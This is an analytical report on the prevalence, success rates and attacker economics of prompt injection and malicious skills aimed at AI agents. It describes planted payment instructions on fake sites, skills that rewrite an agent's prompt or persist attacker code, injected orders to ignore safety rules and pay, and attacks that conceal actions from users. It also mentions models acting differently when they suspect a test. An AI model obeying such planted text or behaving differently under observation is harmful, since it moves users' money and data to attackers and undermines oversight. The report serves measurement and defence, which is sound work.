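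In a test closer to a real attack, Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it general instructions to help developers with coding problems, and exposed it to the fake documentation page. The agent ran in a sandbox with no real money and no spending limit. Of the 26 models that Zscaler tried, four made the payment: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.2 90B Vision.

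The 15% figure is the share of models (four out of 26). It could equal the attack's success rate only if real agents used the 26 models equally and each model behaved the same way on every visit. One widely used model could affect the success rate more than ten rarely used ones.

For the fake DeBank site, the result depended on what else the agent had read. No model accepted the site when Zscaler also supplied the official one. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given other sources but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake page. Zscaler calls its results "measurable real-world impact", though it ran both tests in its own laboratory. Neither study replaces red-team success rates, which measure how often attackers succeed when they adapt their text to the target system.

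### Malicious skills and packages

In an agent supply-chain attack, the user installs a malicious skill or tool server and often gives it access as well, whereas an attacker who puts an injection on a web page has to wait for an agent to read it. Counts of supply-chain attacks are much higher than counts of serious injections on web pages.

The security company ESET (2026) reported in its threat review for the first half of the year that the number of skills it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 between March and May. Over the same months, the number of unique skills it had scanned rose from 60,000 to almost 900,000, so the malicious share fell from about 1% to 0.3%. Either attackers or their tools were producing more malicious skills, or ESET was finding more of those that already existed. The higher count doesn't show that users became more likely to pick a malicious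 skill.

ESET's "malicious" label also covers more than attacks on agents. Some blocked skills help the agent's user attack other people's systems, for example by stealing credentials with the hacking tool Mimikatz. A criminal might install such a skill on purpose. In the four-way classification, this is AI used as the attacker's tool, so it doesn't belong in a count of attacks on agents. Another blocked skill loaded the user's API key for a legitimate purpose, but ESET was concerned that its author could later change the instructions and steal the key.

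Academic counts give similar or lower shares. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a scan of about 150,000 skills from seven registries. The detector flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400 as malicious, so about a third were false alarms. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 by observing their behaviour. It also repeats a much higher figure from Cisco, which said in March 2026 that the ClawHavoc campaign had planted over 800 malicious skills in one registry, ClawHub.

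| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESET, early in its scan | 60,000 | about 600 | 1% |
| ESET, by the end of May 2026 | almost 900,000 | over 3,000 | 0.3% |
| *MalSkills* | about 150,000 | 400 | 0.3% |
| Study cited in *SKILLLITE* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.2% |
| Cisco on ClawHavoc, in ClawHub alone | about 4,000 (implied) | over 800 | about 20% |

One campaign can dominate a registry for a time. *MalSkillBench* (2026), an analysis of 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub, likewise concludes that its sample reflects a few large campaigns. A monthly count of new malicious skills may therefore jump because one group uploaded several hundred files, and fall again when the registry removes them. The counts in the table don't measure how many people installed the skills or lost anything.

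The same analysis describes most of the 703 as ordinary supply-chain abuse applied to skills. Of 82 skills that hid a payload behind a harmless description, *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) classifies 34 as installers for malicious code. One skill described as a stock analysis tool sent its requests through a server that the attacker controlled.

Some skills exploit the agent itself. *MalSkillBench* describes one that made every later agent session fetch and run the attacker's code, even after the user had stopped using the skill. Others rewrote the agent's prompt to give it a new identity. A skill can also present theft as a normal part of the job, for instance by describing code that reads passwords as "authentication setup". This method is AI-specific only if the agent has to accept the description before it will run the code. An investigator may have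 to run the skill to find out whether it does.

Two well-known package attacks are easier to classify. In September 2025 the developer of postmark-mcp, a tool server that lets agents send email, added a line of code that secretly copied every message to an outside address. An agent using it could follow its user's instructions exactly and still leak the mail.

The other is the LiteLLM compromise of March 2026, in which attackers published backdoored releases. Forcepoint attributes it to a group called TeamPCP and describes the compromised software as a tool for harvesting credentials. The claim that an autonomous bot carried out the attack may come from press accounts that merged two separate attacks. Either way, it was a conventional attack on agent infrastructure. Some LiteLLM users don't run agents, so a count of its victims would overstate the number of agents affected.

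### Cases with a claimed loss

Confirming a loss from prompt injection requires an identifiable victim, evidence that the injected text caused the agent's action, and an account of what the victim lost. Some of the best-known cases meet only part of that standard.

| Date | Victim | Method | Reported loss | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The prize fund held by the agent Freysa | Direct prompt injection | $47,000 | Strong that the money moved, weak as evidence of crime |
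| December 2025 | No advertising platform named | Hidden text aimed at an AI ad reviewer | None | Real attempt, no confirmed success |
| Mid-2026 | Nobody named | Hidden payment instructions on fake sites | "Financial losses", with no amount | Weak, because Zscaler's own account doesn't show them |

Freysa was a public game in which players paid to try to persuade an AI agent to hand over its money. The winning message worked on a real agent that controlled real money, which is more than most demonstrations achieve. But the organisers had invited the attack, so the game isn't evidence that criminals find such attacks worth their time.

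The claim of losses in the last row comes from *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. Its summary, labelled "AI generated", attributes financial losses to the two campaigns that Zscaler found. Zscaler reported that test agents made payments in a sandbox and that a wallet had received no payment of the requested size. A forecaster who counted every entry in such a database as a victim would record a loss that the original research doesn't support.

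Researchers' demonstrations belong in a separate list, however serious the flaw. Researchers used GeminiJack and ForcedLeak to expose flaws that could make real products leak data. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* (Gibney, August 2026) describes a laboratory test of a single unprotected email summariser, with success criteria set in advance, though its title could easily be mistaken for news of a breach.

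Public lists may also omit real losses, because victims may report them as ordinary card fraud and a company that finds the cause may have no duty to publish it. A short list of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that losses are rare.

### Sorting the incidents

The four-way classification can now be applied to seven incidents in which the attacker got at least part of what they wanted.

| Incident | Class |
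|---|---|
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Conventional method on a conventional target |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Conventional method on an agent's access (arguable) |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Conventional method on an agent's infrastructure |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Conventional method on an agent's infrastructure |
| Freysa, November 2024 | AI-specific method on an agent |
| s1ngularity, August 2025 | AI used as the attacker's tool |
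| Data theft reported by Spain's regulator, September 2026 | AI used as the attacker's tool |

Four of the seven cases were attacks on agents or their infrastructure, but only the attack on Freysa used an AI-specific method. Counting only attacks that used AI-specific methods therefore lowers the share of attacks on agents from 57% to 14%. Decisions that seem minor also change the share.

| Counting rule | Result |
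|---|---|
| All attacks on agents and their infrastructure | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| The same, without Drift as an attack on an agent | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| AI-specific methods only | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| AI-specific methods only, leaving out the Freysa contest | 0 of 6 (0%) |
| AI-specific methods only, adding four attempts with no known success | 5 of 11 (45%) |

The four attempts in the last row are the ad-review page, the $5,000 PayPal page and Zscaler's two campaigns. Adding them raises the AI-specific share from 14% to 45%, although nobody has shown that any of them worked. The comparison is also unfair because it omits failed conventional phishing emails, which would outnumber everything else in the table.

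These percentages do not estimate the true share of attacks on agents, because the seven incidents are prominent ones and news coverage favours attacks that involve AI. A fair sample would include thousands of ordinary breaches in the first class. Even when everyone agrees on the facts, changing the definition lowers the share among these seven incidents from 57% to 14%.

Combining larger datasets doesn't solve the problem if they count different things. A breach has a victim, but a malicious skill may never have had a user, so adding ESET's 3,000 malicious skills to the 22,624 breaches in Verizon's chart of action categories would misleadingly attribute about 12% of the total to agents. To estimate a share from skills, a forecaster would need to know how many installations led to stolen data or money, and how many of those thefts depended on the model following the attacker's text.

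## Estimating how often an attack on an agent succeeds

A planted instruction causes harm only if an agent follows it. Researchers measure how often that happens with the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted under stated test conditions. The rate can change greatly with the conditions. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's recent Gemini models followed fewer than 1% of the human-written attacks from an earlier public competition. But the paper's automated attacker succeeded against the most resistant of those models, Gemini 4 Argon, in 34 of 100 scenarios.

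### What each kind of test holds constant

A fixed test set pairs ordinary tasks with prewritten injections. AgentDojo, a widely used test set, places the injections in the results that an agent's tools return. Every model receives the same injections, so comparisons between models are fair. But developers can train against known attacks, and according to Kurakin and colleagues, such attacks had stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025.

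An adaptive test fixes the task, the attacker's goal and the number of tries, but lets the attack change. A program plants an injection, then uses the agent's response to rewrite the text for the next try. Adaptive tests give higher success rates than non-adaptive tests of the same agent because each try can build on the last and the test counts a success if any try works. According to Kurakin and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences this way in 2025 and raised success rates from nearly 0% to over 90%.

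"Adaptive" can also mean just that the attacker knows which defence is in place. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses separate terms for the two meanings, and readers should check which one a vendor means when it claims adaptive testing.

A public competition sets the scenarios and rules, but the attackers differ in skill and choose their own targets. The success rate also depends heavily on whether it is measured per agent or per chat. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou gives a 100% success rate for an earlier competition because entrants broke every agent at least once. They produced one violation every 25 chats, which is a rate of 4% per chat.

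### What human attackers achieved

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In each of 41 scenarios, the entrant controlled one piece of content, such as an email or a code comment, and tried to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent's final reply also hid what had happened.

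Entrants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2% of all attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer models. Even at 0.5% per attempt, entrants succeeded against Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the final results.

The concealment rule lowers these figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also met the conditions for the reply. A thief who needs only one payment may not care what the agent tells its user afterwards, so 16% would be the better starting figure for that kind of attack. Ignoring the reply in the same way raises the figure for Opus 4.5 from 0.5% to about 2%.

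Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because entrants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers rarely know that much. However, the rates also average over beginners and failed drafts, and a few skilled entrants influenced the results disproportionately. A professional who sends only well-tested text could succeed more often than the average, even with less information.

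The researchers also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who develops an attack on a more resistant model can therefore reuse it on many others.

The organiser, Gray Swan, sells red-teaming and monitoring, so it benefits when agents look vulnerable. Staff from several model developers helped write the study and would like their own models to look good. The competition hid the models' names, so it was at least harder for entrants to favour or avoid a particular company's models.

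### What developers publish about their own models

Anthropic publishes the most detail on how often attacks succeed. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the company's July 2026 results for Claude Opus 5. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. The rates for the previous model, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Among other companies' models, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate within 15 attempts, at 16.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 20.0%.

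Anthropic reported this comparison, in which its own model came first. According to TechFeed, the company developed the benchmark with Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes after Claude models had nearly reached the limit of an older one. The new benchmark uses 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. Because the attacks come from a collection, the 2.0% is closer to the success rate of a fixed set of attacks than to the rate a determined attacker could achieve by working on Opus 5 directly.

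The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Opus 5 as a browsing agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. If the scenarios count as independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it covers.

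The other two large developers, OpenAI and Google, have published less. VentureBeat compared the companies' safety documents. It found that OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, from an internal test of known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. It found no injection test in Google's documents for Gemini 3. Google's under-1% figure for recent Gemini models comes from its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. The three companies ran different tests, so a forecaster can't rank them from their own figures.

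The success rate of attacks on one model can also differ greatly between settings. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards.

### What a team of AI attackers achieved

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an attacker from 16 AI agents in eight teams. The agents shared notes and a ranking of the best attempts. Together, the agents could query the target at most 320 times per scenario, and the researchers measured the attacker's effort in queries rather than money. The strongest attacker ran on Gemini 4 Argon.

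| Target model | Scenarios broken within 150 queries | Within 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

These figures are the shares of scenarios in which the attack succeeded after many queries, so they aren't comparable with the competition's 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt. The test also favoured the attacker. The attacker's goal was a random and mostly harmless action, such as logging someone's blood pressure, which a model is unlikely to refuse on safety grounds. The researchers had also switched off the defences that Google runs outside the Gemini models. In a smaller test with those defences on and AgentDojo's malicious goals, a version of the attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6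 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries.

The attacker's ability made a large difference. The weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash broke Gemini 4 Argon in none of the 100 scenarios within 150 queries, compared with 13 for Argon attacking itself. Attackers running on open-weight models, which a criminal could operate without a provider watching, broke Argon in about 3% of scenarios at most. The success rate against the same target could therefore rise from this year to next as better attacking models become available.

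### Persuading an agent, with and without injection

An attacker can also persuade an agent to send money by posing as a relative or colleague. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated apps for payments, shopping, work and other everyday tasks. GPT-5.4 played the attacker, chatting with the agent over many turns and gradually raising its demands, for example from $50 for parking to a $3,000 deposit for surgery. In a second set of runs, its messages also contained injected orders to ignore the safety rules and pay immediately.

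The researchers ran 11 unmodified models on the Chinese tasks. On average, adding injection raised the success rate from 54% to 64% but cut the loss per task from about ¥1,530 to ¥630. The effect varied widely between models, as the results for six of them show.

| Model | Success without injection | Success with injection | Average loss without | Average loss with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | ¥67 | ¥437 |
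| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | ¥53 | ¥496 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | ¥142 | ¥46 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% | ¥1,207 | ¥506 |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% | ¥1,737 | ¥1,170 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | ¥3,536 | ¥891 |

With injection, attacks succeeded more often against eight of the 11 models, but losses fell for nine and rose only for the two from OpenAI. According to He, Han and colleagues, losses fell because a blunt injected order interrupts the con's gradual escalation, so the agent either pays a small sum early or refuses altogether. They think Opus 4.6 did better under injection because recognising the injected text made it more suspicious of the whole conversation.

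The explanation for the losses is plausible, but the study didn't test it separately. The success rate also counts leaked credentials, so some of the extra successes may have involved no payment. For the OpenAI models, the slow con had earned so little that there was hardly any escalation to interrupt.

In the four-way classification, the plain con is a conventional method used against an agent. Adding prompt injection makes the attack look AI-specific, but the con worked on Qwen3-8B almost as often without it. Classifying all those thefts as prompt injection would overstate the injection's effect.

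### Why one rate for all injections misleads

Injections also vary, and *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić et al., 2026) sorts them by nine two-way distinctions, including whether the text comes from a source the system trusts, whether the user can see it, whether it takes effect only under a certain condition, and whether it alters the agent's memory. Each distinction changes which defences can work. For example, a control that limits what untrusted email can trigger may miss an instruction that entered the agent's memory last week and now looks like trusted guidance.

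Nine two-way distinctions produce 144 pairs of properties (36 pairs of distinctions, with four combinations each). Chang and colleagues found that nine benchmarks together left 13% of these pairs, or about 19, untested. When they generated variants of 40 AgentDojo cases to fill such gaps, they found some successful attacks that the original cases had not revealed.

Suppose a hypothetical defence lets through 1% of immediate attacks and 50% of attacks that wait in memory. A test set with 95% immediate attacks would give an overall success rate of 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 3.5%. If attackers then divided their efforts equally between the two kinds, the rate against the same defence would be 25.5%. A forecaster therefore needs a separate rate for each kind of attack and an estimate of the mix that attackers will use.

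### Repeated attempts

If each of k attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. With p = 1% and k = 100, this is 63%. People often use the formula to argue that a low success rate offers little protection against a persistent attacker.

But a measured rate of 1% could also mean that 1% of agents always obey a particular injection and 99% never do. In that case, repeating the attack on the same agent doesn't help, and the chance of success after 100 attempts is still 1%. An attacker who tries 100 different agents once each does have the 63% chance the formula gives of finding at least one that obeys, but the formula greatly overstates the chance that 100 attempts on a single agent will succeed.

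Published results for repeated attempts show how inaccurate the formula can be. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the rest from Schneier.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula's prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
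| Opus 4.5, same test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | practically 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the success rate in every row. This would happen if some targets were harder than others, because the attack would succeed early on the easy ones and leave the hard ones for later attempts. For Opus 4.5, a simple mixture fits all three measurements. If each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of cases and no chance in the other 37%, the predicted success rates are 4.7%, 34% and 63% for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Other mixtures would also fit, and a better attack might succeed in the remaining 37% of cases, but a single success probability for all cases does not fit.

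If the attacker learns from earlier attempts, the error goes the other way and the estimate is too low. The agent teams broke Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries. At that pace they would have reached about 26% by 320 queries, but they reached 34%. With only 100 scenarios, chance could explain some of the gap, but later attempts may well have been better than earlier ones.

Attempts are also not independent when they repeat the same trick. He, Wang and colleagues ran two attack programs against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against three new attacks. Under the worst of these, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection followed the injected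 instructions in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy did so in 11. The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups they tried.

Their explanation is that a program which finds a working trick keeps using it in new words. Both programs had a mechanism to encourage variety, but it responded to differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. According to *AutoPI* (2026), most earlier programs for generating injections aimed to succeed with few queries and did not make variety an explicit goal. The retraining experiment is small, and Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them.

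The public competition offers more direct evidence of repetition. One entrant submitted 63 nearly identical texts that succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If 100 attempts consist of five tricks in 20 wordings each, and the wording makes no difference, they count as only five independent attempts. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is then 4.9%, compared with 63% for 100 independent attempts.

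### From a laboratory rate to a field rate

In most laboratory tests, the agent always reads the attacker's text and always has the tool needed to carry out the attack. Outside the laboratory, an attack succeeds only if each of several steps does, so its success rate is the product of the steps' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

Consider an attacker who emails a payment instruction to 10,000 employees. All the probabilities below are invented.

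| Step | Probability | Attacks remaining |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reads the email | 20% | 2,000 |
| The agent has permission to pay | 30% | 600 |
| The agent obeys | 2% | 12 |
| No control or person stops the payment | 50% | 6 |
| The attacker collects the money | 50% | 3 |

The success rate in the laboratory would be 2%, but in the field it is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. Whether three payments would be worth the attacker's effort depends on the costs and the alternatives.

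The hardest figure to choose is how often an agent obeys the attacker's text. Khodayari and colleagues' 1.6% for text found on real web pages is a reasonable estimate for careless attackers, though most of that text asked for harmless things. A careful attacker could open an account with the same agent, test text privately and send only what worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models that had originally obeyed them, at least half succeeded again. Using 50% instead of 2% in the example gives 75 thefts instead of three. Fifty percent is probably too high, because the reruns used the same conversation, and an attacker can't know what else each victim's agent has read.

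The steps may also depend on each other. For example, companies that let agents make payments may dislike approval requirements. The chance that nobody stops a payment might then be 90% among agents that can pay, and using a general figure of 50% would understate thefts by almost half.

Some laboratory rates already account for some of the defenses an attack must get past. After 200 attempts on Opus 4.6's graphical interface, the attack success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A forecaster who starts from 57.1% should not reduce the estimate again for the same safeguards. Zscaler's payment test had no spending limit, so a forecaster who uses its result should reduce it for any limit that real users set.

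Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, voiced that suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If such models are more careful during suspected tests, laboratory tests will underestimate how often attacks on them succeed.

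Small errors in the five steps can combine into a large one. If each estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, but the product is still typically off by a factor of 2<sup>√5</sup>, or about 4.7. The example's estimate of three thefts then becomes a range from fewer than one to about 14. Better data on how many agents read outside email and can make payments would narrow that range as much as another red-team study would.

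## Comparing the attacker's returns from each method

A criminal can send a million phishing emails to people, or a million emails written for the agents that read people's mail. Which pays better depends on how many targets each method reaches, how often it works and what a success is worth. For a mass campaign against agents, the profit is

N × r × p × v − C

where N is the number of messages sent and r is the share read by a suitable agent, meaning one with the tools and permissions the attack needs. The success rate once such an agent has read the message is p, the cash value of a success is v, and the cost of the campaign is C. For conventional phishing, the profit is

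N × q × w − C

where q is the share of messages that succeed and w is the value of each success.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Phishing people | Attacking agents |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Messages read by a suitable agent | not needed | 20,000 (r = 2%) |
| Successes | 500 (q = 0.05%) | 400 (p = 2%) |
| Value of each success | $20 | $40 |
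| Revenue | $10,000 | $16,000 |

If both campaigns cost the same to run, C cancels out, and the agent campaign earns as much as phishing when each of its 400 successes is worth $25 (400 × $25 = $10,000). In general, the break-even value is qw/rp. At $40 per success, the agent campaign earns $6,000 more than phishing, so an attacker who must first spend $30,000 on tools, learning and cash-out arrangements (the switching cost) recovers it after five campaigns.

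In this model, p is the probability that every step succeeds, from the agent reading the message to the attacker collecting the money, so it is usually lower than a laboratory success rate. In the earlier example of 10,000 emails, p would be 0.5%, not 2%.

The next table shows how much more or less than phishing the agent campaign earns at $40 per success, as r and p change.

| | p = 0.2% | p = 2% | p = 20% |
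|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5% | −$9,600 | −$6,000 | +$30,000 |
| r = 2% | −$8,400 | +$6,000 | +$150,000 |
| r = 10% | −$2,000 | +$70,000 | +$790,000 |

Doubling r has the same effect as doubling p, because the model multiplies them. Measured values of p range from 0.2% for a single attempt on Claude Opus 5 to about 50% for reruns of attacks that had already worked, a 250-fold difference. An attacker can raise p by choosing weaker models and testing the text in private, but can't make more people use agents. For an attacker choosing targets today, p therefore matters most. Over several years, r could matter as much. If the number of suitable agents doubles while better models halve p, the attacker's revenue doesn't change.

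The attacker recovers the $30,000 cost of switching after five campaigns if p stays at 2%. If developers' fixes cut p by 10% after each campaign, the extra earnings per campaign fall from $6,000 to $4,400, $2,960, $1,664 and $498, a total of about $15,500, after which phishing pays better again. Even with a 5% cut after each campaign, the extra earnings total about $28,400, so the attacker never recovers the full cost.

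### Why attackers keep using what works

Switching costs can explain why criminals ignore most of the weaknesses open to them. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, note that mass attacks on the web use about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases. They model an attacker who has a working exploit and must decide when to pay for another. Patching gradually removes the victims that the old exploit can reach. In simplified notation, the best time to wait is

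T = (1/δ) × log[K/m − A × δ/(λ + δ)]

where K is the cost of building the new exploit, m is the revenue from each machine, and A is the number of extra machines the new exploit would reach. Owners patch at rate λ, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future money. A costlier exploit lengthens the wait, and a larger number of extra machines shortens it.

An injection sent by email arrives in mailboxes that phishing already reaches, so A includes only the victims phishing would have missed. If there are few such victims, attackers have little reason to adopt injection quickly. But A could be large if agents obey messages that their owners would have ignored.

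The researchers tested their model on attacks that Symantec's security products recorded on more than a million computers over up to three years. For about 800 days after a first attack, a machine was more likely to face another attack on the same vulnerability than on a new one. The predicted pattern held for plug-ins, but the results for servers were mixed. Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, had already reported that an exploit lasts about two years before another replaces it. That study also used Symantec's data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

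The data date from 2013 or earlier, and Symantec could record only the attacks its products recognised. If those products missed the newest exploits, attackers would look slower to adopt them than they were. In the model, the delay can also disappear as K approaches zero, and AI tools that help write exploits or injections lower K.

Sharing tools also lowers each attacker's cost. According to Allodi and colleagues, mass attackers seldom develop their own attacks and mostly use shared ones, for example by buying them in underground markets. If 30 customers split the $30,000 in the worked example, each pays $1,000 and recovers it in the first campaign.

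Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) makes a broader argument to explain why most internet users seem to come to no harm in a given year, although many have weak defences. It argues that an attacker who targets a whole population needs to profit on average. Knowing a pet's name might open an occasional bank account, but finding out a million pets' names would cost more than those accounts would yield.

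Some attacks on agents also require research that the attacker may not recoup. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Long Con on the Web*, built fraudulent websites that gave coding agents five pieces of real help and then asked for something harmful, such as sending a confirmation letter in the company's name. The attack succeeded in 71.4% of cases across 56 simulated business settings and three agents, with up to two tries per case. But the attacker has to know five things about the task beforehand, including the workflow, what the agent will search for and which authority it will trust. If that research costs $2,000 per site and each success is worth $40, the attacker needs 50 successes per site to break even, and there may not be many agents doing that exact task.

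Attackers may also avoid sophisticated methods when simpler ones work. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese and colleagues contrasted academic attacks on machine learning, which often calculate the best change to an input, with three real-world cases where attackers used much simpler tactics. Three cases are too few to show how common this is, but most of the malicious skills found so far also use ordinary malware. A forecaster who takes p from the best research attack should therefore check whether a criminal would pay to develop it.

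### The market-share threshold for Mac malware

Forecasters faced a similar question in the 2000s, when criminals wrote malware mainly for Windows and mostly left Apple's computers alone. *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)* (O'Donnell, 2008) used game theory to predict when that would change.

Let f be the share of computers that aren't Macs, and let d be the share of attacks that antivirus software stops on them. O'Donnell assumed that Macs had no antivirus protection and that every infected computer was worth the same amount. An attacker then earns in proportion to (1 − d)f from the majority and 1 − f from Macs. The two are equal when

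(1 − d)f = 1 − f, so f = 1/(2 − d)

The Mac share at that point is 1 − f, or (1 − d)/(2 − d). With d = 0.8, this gives 0.2/1.2, or 16.7%. The Apple news site MacSurfer gives the same equation and solution, f = 5/6. FutureFive quotes O'Donnell as saying that Macs would not appeal to attackers until they reached one-sixth of the market, though its writer thought the figure arbitrary.

In April 2012 the Flashback malware infected more than 600,000 Macs, according to an analysis by the antivirus company Kaspersky (Greenberg, 2012, *Researchers Confirm Flashback Trojan Infects 600,000 Macs, Used For Click Fraud*). *Musings* (;login:, 2012) put the Mac share at about 11% at the time, well below the threshold.

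O'Donnell's explanation was that antivirus software had become better than he assumed. In a March 2012 test, the weakest product detected 93.1% of samples, and MacSurfer calculated that a 93% rate would lower the threshold to 6.5%. Macs had passed that share years earlier, so the corrected model predicts the shift too early. A detection rate of about 87.6% would put the threshold at 11%. Flashback is therefore a weak test of the model, because choosing a plausible detection rate can make the model fit. Test collections may also contain malware that is easier to detect than the new variants O'Donnell had in mind.

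The Mac share was also uncertain. Engadget's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* (2011) cited both Gartner's figure of 9.7% of new computer sales in late 2010 and an estimate, based on website visits, of 11.7% to 17.6% in the US, Canada and several European countries. By the website measure, some countries had already passed 16.7%. Anyone forecasting from a threshold has to say beforehand how they will measure the share.

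Mac malware took years to grow after Flashback. Wardle (2015), in *Writing Bad @$$ Malware for OS X*, counted about 50 new families in five years. By January 2021, Wardle (2021), in *The Mac Malware of 2020*, thought Mac malware had grown, "perhaps even reaching parity" with Windows. But in the dataset used in *Characterizing TTPs in the macOS Threat Landscape* (Lastanao Miró, Carrillo-Mondéjar and Rodríguez, 2026), 2023 and 2024 account for about 77% of recorded malicious activity. That doesn't fit well with parity by 2021, unless the two sources measure different things or the dataset holds too few old samples.

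The expense and effort of switching from Windows to Macs, which O'Donnell admitted he had left out, probably explain part of the delay. A security researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* said that ready-made Windows malware had been on sale for years, often for hundreds or thousands of dollars, while attackers targeting Macs had to build their own tools. Flashback's suspected author may have had less to learn than most, because he probably already knew how to make money from it. Flashback earned its money from Google's advertising networks, and Krebs on Security (2013) found that he was active on forums for spammers and for people who manipulate search results and advertising revenue.

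For agents, two of O'Donnell's assumptions are especially doubtful. Agents have defences, and a hijacked agent may be worth far more or less than a deceived person. If defences on the minority stop a share e of attacks and a success there is worth k times as much, the threshold becomes

(1 − d)/[(1 − d) + k(1 − e)]

The results below keep d at 80%. The other values are illustrative.

| Share of attacks stopped on the minority (e) | Relative value of a success (k) | Threshold |
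|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 16.7% |
| 80% | 1 | 50% |
| 98% | 1 | 91% |
| 98% | 10 | 50% |
| 98% | 50 | 16.7% |

If agents resist 98% of attacks, a successful attack on an agent must be worth 50 times as much as one on a person to bring the threshold back to 16.7%. Repairs to agents can also reach users faster, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for all users at once. By contrast, Apple left the flaw that Flashback exploited open for 48 days after Oracle had fixed it on other systems.

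The assumption that each target belongs to one group or the other fails most clearly. Unlike a computer, which was either a Mac or not, a mailbox can have both a human reader and an agent.

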